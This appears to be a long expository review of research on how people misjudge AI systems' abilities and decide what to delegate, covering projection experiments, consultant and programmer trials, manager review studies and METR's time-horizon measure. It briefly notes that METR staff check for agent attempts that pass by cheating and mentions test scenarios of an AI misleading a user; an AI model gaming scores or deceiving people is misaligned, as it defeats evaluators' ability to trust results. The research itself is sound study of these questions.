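As AI improves, a manager like this would at first be too slow to adopt it, even for tasks it already does better than people, and would then use it for too many tasks.

The researchers tested the prediction with two sets of problems. People got 78% of the easy set right and 23% of the hard set, while the AI got 66% of each. If the work consists of equal numbers of both, the possible decisions have these success rates:

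| Easy problems | Hard problems | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| People | AI | 72% |
| AI | AI | 66% |
| People | People | 50.5% |
| AI | People | 44.5% |

Participants made 60 delegation decisions, 30 from each set, and after each one they learned whether the person or AI they had picked had succeeded. They then made a final decision about who would do ten more problems of each kind. Some participants saw an AI with a name, Morgan, a human-like logo and text that appeared as if someone were typing it. Others saw the same AI described as a black box, in language that avoided any reference to humans.

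After all 60 decisions, 34% of participants who had worked with Morgan gave the AI all the work, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the black box. The best split was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group. Because full adoption lowers success by only six percentage points at these success rates, presenting the AI as a black box raised average success by roughly one percentage point. The experiment is better evidence of how people reason than of how much a firm would gain by changing how it presents its software.

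The samples were also small, at 59 and 58 people, so the difference in full adoption amounts to about eleven participants. In an earlier, larger sample of 150 and 159 people, the black-box presentation also reduced full adoption, but it didn't increase the share who chose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many of these participants had misjudged which set people found harder, and they ran the smaller sample with the sets labelled as grade-school and high-school problems. Their explanation is plausible, and the data they report on participants' beliefs support it, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. The black-box presentation also made people expect less of the AI from the start, which alone could have discouraged full adoption. After adjusting for those initial expectations, the difference was still about 20 percentage points.

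### Reasonable and unreasonable errors

People project onto AI systems both their sense of which tasks are hard and their way of interpreting wrong answers. A person who mishears a question usually answers a similar one, so an answer that is wildly off the subject makes us wonder whether he is competent. Dreyfuss and Raux tested for the same reaction to an AI system using Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a parent's question to a library of staff-checked answers, and when it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question.

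The researchers searched real conversations for pairs in which two users asked the same thing in different words and both got useless answers. In one pair, a user who asked which brand of car seat to buy got advice about where in the car to install it, while the other user got advice about brands of baby food. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was far more likely to make one of the misunderstandings than the other.

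Another 905 people, all parents or expecting a child, each read five conversations. The first three contained helpful answers and were the same for everybody. The last two contained failures, which were reasonable for 451 participants and unreasonable for 454. Expectations of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the unreasonable failures, and trust fell 75% further. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the others. Over the next three weeks, about 15 people (3.3%) in the reasonable-failure group and about 6 (1.3%) in the other group used it.

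This experiment is closer to ordinary use than the mathematics, but it rests on five pairs of conversations. All of them came from the same chatbot, and users rate most of its answers as very helpful, so the strange errors weren't evidence that this chatbot was bad. But the experiment can't show whether chatbots that make strange errors are worse on average. If they are, a parent who knew nothing else about Dewey would have some reason to be put off by the baby food.

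In an interview (Zaino, 2025, *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*), Raux suggested that developers could give more weight in training to avoiding the mistakes that people find most damning. That would make users more willing to trust the system, but it might also remove the visible errors that remind them to check its work.

### How a better model can do worse

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, study these inferences more generally. Their human generalization function describes how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief that it will answer another correctly. These beliefs matter because people choose which questions to give a model, so its performance in use depends on both its abilities and people's beliefs about it.

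They prove that one model can be at least as good as another on every question and still do worse in use. The proof needs only two questions, one that the better model gets wrong and one that the weaker model gets right. If people give the better model only the first question and the weaker model only the second, the better model scores 0% and the weaker one 100%. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

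They also give a more natural example. A narrow model can do only arithmetic, and its user learns to give it nothing else. A broader model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, a gap that few people would expect. Its user sees some good answers and gives it all three kinds of question. If there are equal numbers of each, the broader model gets two out of three right. If a correct answer is worth 1 and an undetected error is worth −*a*, as in the delegation rule, the broader model is worth 2 − *a* for every three questions, while the narrow model is worth 1. The broader model is therefore worse whenever an undetected error does more harm than a correct answer does good.

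Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments to find out how people generalize. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered another question correctly, and then gave a new estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. With randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimates. For example, they didn't revise an estimate about arithmetic after seeing a correct answer about a television comedy. The researchers therefore trained an algorithm to look for pairs that would change people's estimates, and used it to choose most of the later questions.

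BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict from the text of two questions whether people would revise their estimates. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, it would rate the first as more likely to do so about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions also matched the data in that people were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (an average chance of 46%) than after a right one (32%).

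The study's best-known result concerns high stakes. Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models by how well people's beliefs about each model matched its answers. Each correct answer added people's confidence in the model to its score, and each wrong answer added their doubt, multiplied by *a*. A higher *a* corresponds to a higher delegation threshold.

| Delegation threshold | GPT-4 | The seven other models |
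|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 to 0.528 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 to 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 to 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 to 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at thresholds of 50% and 90% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. However, the best and worst scores at 99% differ by only 0.013, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions. Nearly all the weight at that threshold falls on questions a model got wrong, so the scores imply an average confidence of roughly 62% in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% in those of Alpaca, a much smaller model. A second scoring method also put GPT-4 last at 99%, again by a small margin.

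These beliefs were also BERT's estimates of what people would have thought about each pair. BERT was trained on people's judgments of unnamed models, so its estimates leave out whatever users knew about GPT-4's reputation. The score also adds up degrees of confidence regardless of whether anyone was confident enough to delegate. A user who required 99% confidence would have refused most of these questions whichever model was available. The evidence that GPT-4 did worse in use is therefore weak, although the proof that a better model can do so is sound.

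### Predicting people by the same rule

Any claim that people misjudge AI needs a comparison with how well they judge one another. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), a news article about the research, reports that participants were quite good at predicting people and much worse at predicting language models. The evidence is in an appendix to the paper, which covers high-school chemistry questions and short logic puzzles. Fifteen people supplied the human answers, and the comparison used 585 pairs of questions. When participants were more confident that a person would answer correctly, the person was more often right. This relationship was much less clear for language models.

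Vafa and colleagues describe this as a small test and call for a larger one. One useful feature is that participants knew some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which were which, so they couldn't apply a different rule to each. The difference in accuracy must therefore have come from the answers. Participants' habits of inference worked better for people's pattern of successes than for the models', as one would expect if the models had gaps where people seldom do.

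### How beliefs carry over from one task to the next

People may also expect an AI system's abilities to be more even than a person's. In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). After each set, the participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The researchers had chosen AI models that were about as accurate as the people on each topic.

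Without any feedback, participants expected the AI to score 3.0 points more than themselves on a set of 12, and another person to score 0.8 points more. They also expected the AI's scores to vary less from topic to topic. Someone who believes this will take a good result in mathematics as stronger evidence of ability in art history for an AI system than for a colleague. Telling participants the true scores improved their estimates, mostly within the first four to six sets. But after all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above people who had done equally well.

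*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked how people's beliefs about an AI assistant's accuracy changed as they moved between tasks. The 240 participants used one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, in varying order, with ten trials of each. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. On every trial, participants either answered alone or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

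A participant whose estimate at the end of one task was ten points higher than another's began the next task with an estimate three to four points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions believing that the assistant was right 90% of the time would therefore begin the grammar task with an estimate 18 to 24 points higher than someone who finished them believing it was right 30% of the time. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks in their simulation were unrelated, so a rational user would start afresh. Real models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated, however, so a good result in one task is some evidence about the next. Some carry-over is therefore reasonable in real life, and this experiment doesn't establish whether three or four points in ten is too much.

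The experiment also measured how quickly people learned within a task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* sets out the standard of comparison, in which the belief after result number *t* should change by

(result − current belief) / (*n* + *t*),

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number *n* measures how firmly someone holds the initial belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier results. The researchers worked it out for each participant by asking beforehand what he would think if the next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Suppose he starts at 80% with an *n* of 4. One wrong answer should lower his estimate by 80/5, or 16 points, to 64%. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would leave him at 72%.

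Slow learning seems to contradict a 2015 finding by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey that people avoided algorithms after seeing them err, even ones that were better than the alternative. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that it may arise because people want perfect predictions and tolerate few mistakes from an algorithm. Biswas and colleagues describe the 2015 result as a greater loss of trust than Bayes' rule would justify, whereas their own participants reacted too little. Other experiments have found that people prefer algorithmic advice to human advice.

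Projection might reconcile some of these results. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that it can make people too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on whether they see the system succeed at a hard task or fail at an easy one. The studies also measured different things. The half-speed figure is an average over right and wrong answers, with feedback after every trial, while the 2015 experiments measured whether people chose to use an algorithm at all. Even a small drop in a person's estimate of an algorithm's ability can be enough to make her stop delegating to it.

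Distrust can also spread from one system to others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In another, by Manoli and colleagues, people who had seen one AI system cause harm came to distrust AI systems in general, and this generalization was stronger for AI systems than for human beings. The manager may therefore trust the firm's contract agent less after using a travel chatbot that performed badly at home.

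### Which findings will outlast the models

ChatGPT 3.5's 82% on school mathematics and GPT-4's place in the high-stakes ranking are now out of date. A current model may solve nearly every problem in the set that Dreyfuss and Raux used. People who projected human difficulty onto it would still underrate it on the hard problems, but they would no longer overrate it much on the easy ones, and giving it every problem would be the right decision. The harm from projection depends on which problems a system gets wrong, and that can change with each new model.

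The habits of inference are more likely to last, since they belong to the people making the judgments. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) give the clearest argument for this in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. They asked people to make choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategy, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Within each problem, people also expected GPT-4o to lean towards their own choices.

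He and colleagues model a user's prediction of an AI's choice as a weighted average of the user's own choice and the average person's, plus only part of the true gap between the AI and the average person. Suppose the average person would put $60 into a risky investment, the AI would put in $40, and a bold user would put in $80. If the user gives her own choice a weight of a quarter and allows for half the gap, she expects the AI to invest 20 + 45 − 10, or $55. A later AI may close the gap with the average person. But however good it becomes, two users who disagree can't both be right in expecting it to choose as they would. He and colleagues therefore think that projecting one's own preferences is the more durable finding.

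Two other recent papers point in a similar direction, though neither repeats the earlier experiments on newer models. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three preregistered studies of everyday tasks in easy and difficult versions, and concludes that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. The studies concern the gain from using AI, which can be small even when the AI makes no mistakes, so they don't directly confirm the mathematics result. Experts can misjudge AI too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers who use language models to simulate survey participants that a match with human answers on one task can lead them to expect similar matches on related tasks.

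Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model to reach a conclusion similar to that of Vafa and colleagues. In the model, a worker divides limited effort among projects that she does jointly with an AI system. If she judges the system correctly, a larger system always raises total output. If she underrates it, output still grows, but more slowly. If she overrates it, she puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a larger system can lower total output. This can happen even when she chooses the right tasks, because she checks the work too little.

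Rambachan suggested to MIT that people might get better at judging an AI's abilities with practice. But he and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices more accurately, or projected their own preferences onto it much less. They compared different people at one time, so they can't rule out that individuals improve. The trivia players did improve, but they learned the true score after every set, which chatbot users seldom do. Even then, they mainly corrected their estimate of the AI's general level. Learning where it succeeds is harder. After 60 decisions with immediate feedback, a third of the people working with Morgan still gave it the problems that people did better.

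## Experiments with professionals who used AI at work

In most of these laboratory experiments, people judged an AI system on questions in which they had little at stake. Professionals doing their own kind of work know more and have more to lose, so they might notice sooner when a task is beyond a system's abilities. Experiments with consultants, programmers and managers have tested parts of this idea. Most measured how people performed when they used AI, and only some also recorded what people had expected.

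### Consultants and a task chosen to defeat GPT-4

A 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, made "jagged frontier" a common expression. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied 758 of the firm's consultants, about 7% of those in non-managerial posts. The consultants first did a baseline task without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group worked without AI, one used GPT-4 (the most capable model available at the time), and one used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on writing good prompts.

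One group of 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 could produce useful answers to these tasks from simple prompts. The other 373 consultants advised the head of an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, a question with one correct answer.

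| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

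GPT-4 made consultants faster and improved their work on the shoe tasks. When product-design students with footwear experience regraded the answers, they found an even larger gain in quality. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026), consultants who scored in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. Some of that difference is probably due to luck, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, with or without AI.

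The researchers modelled the brand case on the cases BCG uses in job interviews, so it resembled a work-sample test for people. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions, the data and the notes. Consultants who used it were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who worked without it.

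Graders who didn't know the correct answer rated the AI users' arguments as more coherent, even when the consultants had recommended the wrong brand. A manager who takes a well-argued report as a sign of careful analysis, which may be reasonable with a junior colleague, would have trusted some of these wrong answers more.

Prompt training slightly improved the quality of the shoe work. On the brand case, the trained group spent five minutes less than the other GPT-4 users and got fewer answers right, though the statistical evidence for the drop in accuracy is weak (*p* ≈ 0.08). The training covered effective ways of using GPT-4, which is different from knowing which tasks it gets wrong. The training may also have made people more willing to accept GPT-4's answers, but the researchers did not measure this.

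Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested and revised both sets of tasks several times to make sure that GPT-4 would do well on one and badly on the other. A firm therefore can't use the results to estimate how often its consultants will meet a task like the brand case, and that frequency strongly affects whether it should use AI for everything. Suppose AI adds 0.3 to the value of a task like those in the shoe project, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and an undetected error is worth −*a*. On a task like the brand case, AI lowers the chance of success by 0.19, which reduces the expected value by 0.19 × (1 + *a*). If *a* is 1, using AI for everything increases the total expected value as long as fewer than 44% of tasks resemble the brand case. If *a* is 19, that limit falls to about 7%.

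Although the task was selected for failure, it still shows that skilled people doing familiar work can follow an AI system to a wrong answer. Many of the consultants with GPT-4 did so, even though their results could affect their bonuses. They could not have foreseen the failure through human projection, because the researchers had designed the two jobs to be about equally complex for people. However, each consultant did only one of the jobs, and the experiment strongly encouraged those with GPT-4 to use it. Nobody had to choose which tasks to give it or predict whether it would succeed. The experiment therefore shows that consultants relied on GPT-4 too much in this case, but not where they thought its abilities ended. Those limits have also changed since the spring of 2023, and current models may well be able to solve the brand case.

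### Programmers who expected to save time

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they usually used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

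The programmers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, but it made them 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the study, they still believed that AI had shortened the tasks by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%, even though the researchers described the study to them in detail and paid them for accurate forecasts.

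The programmers were much better at predicting which tasks would take a long time. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. This is probably because programmers learn how long each task took, but never learn how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse. Experience can therefore help them predict which tasks will be long without correcting their estimates of how much time AI saves. Some programmers also said that working with AI took less effort, which might have made the time seem shorter.

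Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, and those projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The AI was also unreliable and lacked the programmers' unwritten knowledge of the projects. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. With so few participants, the evidence for each cause is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the idea that the limits of an AI's abilities depend on how much of the relevant knowledge is written down where the system can find it.

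People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial in which programmers estimated their gain at about 35% but actually gained more. It attributes the difference to the earlier trial's tasks, which were small and well defined.

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025, so it isn't a current estimate. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks done with AI took 18% less time among the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

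METR considers even these estimates unreliable because some programmers and tasks were missing from the trial. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that were assigned by coin toss to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more people away. Some programmers did other work while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

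An experiment that loses the people and tasks that gain most from AI understates the average gain. METR therefore thinks the true time saving was probably larger than it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and puts the overall saving at 6%. The figure rises to 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large gains among the missing programmers and tasks. Its estimates range from 5% to 25% across contexts, so a single average may describe few programmers or tasks well.

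Without a reliable trial, the evidence is mostly self-reported. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. The gap would make sense if people use AI to do tasks quickly that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an elaborate dashboard.

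METR doubts that the gains in value were as large as people reported. Its own employees, who knew about the 2025 result, gave lower figures than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented. The tools have improved much since early 2025, and large gains are plausible, but the survey can't show whether people have become better at estimating them.

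### Dividing work between people and AI

If a person and an AI system make different mistakes, a firm can split a job between them, giving each the parts that the other gets wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested how much this could help. They gave questions from nine existing tests to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. These people were not professionals in the subjects, so the study provides only limited evidence about expert work.

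On the eight tests used in the main comparison, the AI got 68.9% of questions right, and the majority answer among the people who tried each question was right 49.9% of the time. On 8.9% of questions, the AI was wrong and the majority answer was right. A manager who could pick out exactly those questions and give them to people would raise accuracy to about 78%. The researchers tried to identify them from how confident the AI and the people said they were in their answers. Their best method reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952, which could easily be due to chance. The AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In three tests of spotting deception, its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance.

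Yet the errors followed patterns that people could describe afterward. In a test that required searching for facts, people did well on questions that a single search could answer, while the AI was better at combining several facts. In one of the deception tests, people noticed manipulation attempts and the AI noticed technical threats. In another, people recognized warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. Sorting work by type might therefore work even though relying on stated confidence did not, but nobody has yet tried it on new questions from these tests.

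Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into parts. GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. If it was less than 80% confident in an answer, it passed that subtask to a person. It then combined all the answers into one. The researchers tried this on 191 questions where the AI was least confident and compared the results with those of people working without help.

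| Type of question | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Understanding a long text | +25 |
| Very hard academic questions | +18 |
| Searching for facts | +10 |
| Spotting deception (three tests) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 |

Each test has so few questions that a handful of answers can change the result substantially. The biggest gain, on long-text subtasks, is also weak evidence about dividing work between people and the AI. The AI passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people, so the improvement must have come almost entirely from letting the AI answer instead.

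The failure on deception is easier to interpret. When GPT-5-mini was given a conversation in which an AI system might have been misleading someone about gardening, it produced subtasks about gardening. None involved checking whether the system was behaving suspiciously, so no one considered it. The same could happen with the supplier contracts. If an agent divides the job into finding the renewal date and finding the notice period, both answers may match the main text of contract 17, and neither subtask will lead anyone to the amendment at the back.

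Showing people the AI's suggestions had a different weakness, because they did little to correct its wrong answers, as with the consultants who used GPT-4. When participants saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy on the questions where it was least confident rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. They improved by 17 points where the AI was right and by only 5 points, which may be due to chance, where it was wrong. They also tended to stick to the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

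### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

Some firms have begun to give AI agents names, job titles and places on the organization chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their firm lists AI agents on its chart. The researchers then tested whether presenting an agent this way changes how carefully managers check its work.

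Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five budgets or job descriptions in which the researchers had planted errors. Everyone got the same documents. One group read that they had drafted the documents themselves using an AI tool, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and a third that a human employee called Alex had written them. Across the 813 managers in the analysis, the stated author made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes.

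The effects appeared only among managers whose firms already put AI agents on their organization charts. Among these managers, those who believed that ALEX-3 had written the documents had an accuracy score 16% lower than the AI tool group's. The score combines the share of errors they found with the share of their corrections that were justified. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. The name Alex did not have the same effect, so the word "employee" alone was probably not the cause. Wiles compared the AI to a spreadsheet in an interview with Dunham (2026) for *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Wiles said that people usually blame themselves for a mistake in a spreadsheet, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to blame Steve.

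This result needs more caution than some summaries suggest. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that the effect was confined to one subgroup. If that subgroup made up 23% of the final sample, each label was tested on only about 60 of its members. Their firms also differed from the rest, such as by being larger, although Wiles and colleagues did not find the same pattern for firm size, industry or AI use. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), doesn't mention the comparison by organization chart, and the detailed analysis plan is not public.

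Managers in the subgroup were also 22 percentage points more likely to request a second review of ALEX-3's documents. Wiles sees this as passing the problem on. But the experiment rewarded managers for requesting a review if they had missed more than half the errors and penalized them for requesting one otherwise. Most had missed more than half, so the extra requests meant that more managers made the right choice.

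The managers' low detection rate matters more for delegation than the label's effect on it. In firms with AI agents on the chart, managers who thought they were checking a tool's work found about 37% of the errors, and those checking ALEX-3's work found about 30%. The time limit was tight, and managers might do better at their own pace. But if the manager with the supplier contracts checks no better than this, and the agent gets 95% of entries right, her check would reduce the share of entries with undetected errors from 5% to about 3%. If an undetected error costs 99 times what a correct entry saves, she can accept such errors in only about 1% of entries.

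### Predicting success and benefiting from AI

Only some of these experiments can show how well someone predicted an AI system's performance, because that requires a prediction as well as a result.

| Experiment | Prediction recorded | Result measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants | None | Quality, correctness and time, with and without AI |
| Becker and colleagues, programmers | Time each task would take with and without AI | Time taken |
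| Xu and colleagues, online participants | Confidence of the AI and of people in their own answers | Correctness |
| Wiles and colleagues, managers | None about the quality of the drafts | Errors found under each label |

People can benefit from AI even if they can't predict where it fails, as long as it helps with nearly all their tasks, as it did with the shoe project. They can also lose by failing to act on accurate predictions. Of the people in the table, only the programmers predicted how AI would affect their work, and their predictions were about time. In none of these experiments did researchers ask professionals how likely an AI system was to get a particular task right, which is the probability needed to apply a delegation threshold.

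Asking the consultants before the brand case how likely GPT-4 was to succeed would have helped explain their mistakes. If they had said 95%, they would have misjudged where its abilities end, and a record of its past failures on similar cases might have helped them. If they had said 50% and used its answer anyway, they would have needed more time or a stronger reason to check the interview notes.

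## Testing AI systems on samples of real work

A firm that has just licensed an AI system has no record of its failures, so it has to rely on tests. Many of the best-known tests began as exams for people. When a law graduate passes one, her employer can infer that she has abilities beyond knowing some law, but can infer less from the same score by an AI system.

### What a bar exam leaves out

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for most American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that this ranking appeared to compare GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time test takers, and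 at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays among those who passed.

Both rankings are now out of date, since current models are far stronger than GPT-4. But even the corrected ranking was weak evidence about whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's work. One difficulty is that a model's training text may include old exam questions, sample answers and revision notes, so the model may reproduce a memorized answer to a standard case but fail when a client's facts are different. Test makers can reduce this risk by using unpublished tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small set of code changes from METR's internal projects.

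Exams and real work also differ in context. An exam question includes every relevant fact, while a practicing lawyer has to work out which facts matter, ask the client for the missing ones, and know what the firm agreed with the other side last year. A new employee learns much of this in the first few weeks, but an AI system has only what its users and tools supply.

Bar examiners, like employers, also assume that candidates have certain abilities, so they don't test whether a candidate would notice that page 7 of a scan is missing or could keep two clients with similar names apart. These may be the abilities most worth testing in an AI system.

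A work sample brings back some of them because the task requires them. But work samples predicted people's job performance only moderately well, and whoever builds one still decides how many of the job's real complications to include.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measure built from samples of work is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

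METR starts by writing self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest takes a person about three seconds and asks the system to identify which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, the system fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and in an eight-hour task, it makes a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

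Next, skilled professionals with about five years' experience are timed as they attempt the tasks, with broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one programmer takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that usable timings were missing for 29% of the tasks, and that METR used an expert's figure for those.

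The AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Staff also look for attempts that got a passing score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, *p*, to the human time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To find the horizon for any other success rate, we rearrange the formula:

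*t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/β).

For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's horizons are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). Those two points imply a β of about 0.81, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
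| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 95% | about 4 minutes | Extension of the curve |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | Extension of the curve |

The last two rows are only illustrations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. But the horizon clearly gets shorter as the required success rate rises, so a two-hour horizon at 50% gives almost no guidance to a manager who needs 95% reliability before delegating a task.

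Kwa and colleagues found that these horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, when the longest was about 110 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a system with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of roughly five to seven hours.

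METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. The January 2026 set had 228 tasks, 31 of which lasted eight hours or more (*Time horizon 1.1*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards and had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

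### What a 27-hour horizon means for a deployer

The 27-hour figure is how long the task takes people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much sooner. The figure also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For most of these tasks, then, the uncertainty was about whether the task was one GPT-5 always completed or one it always failed.

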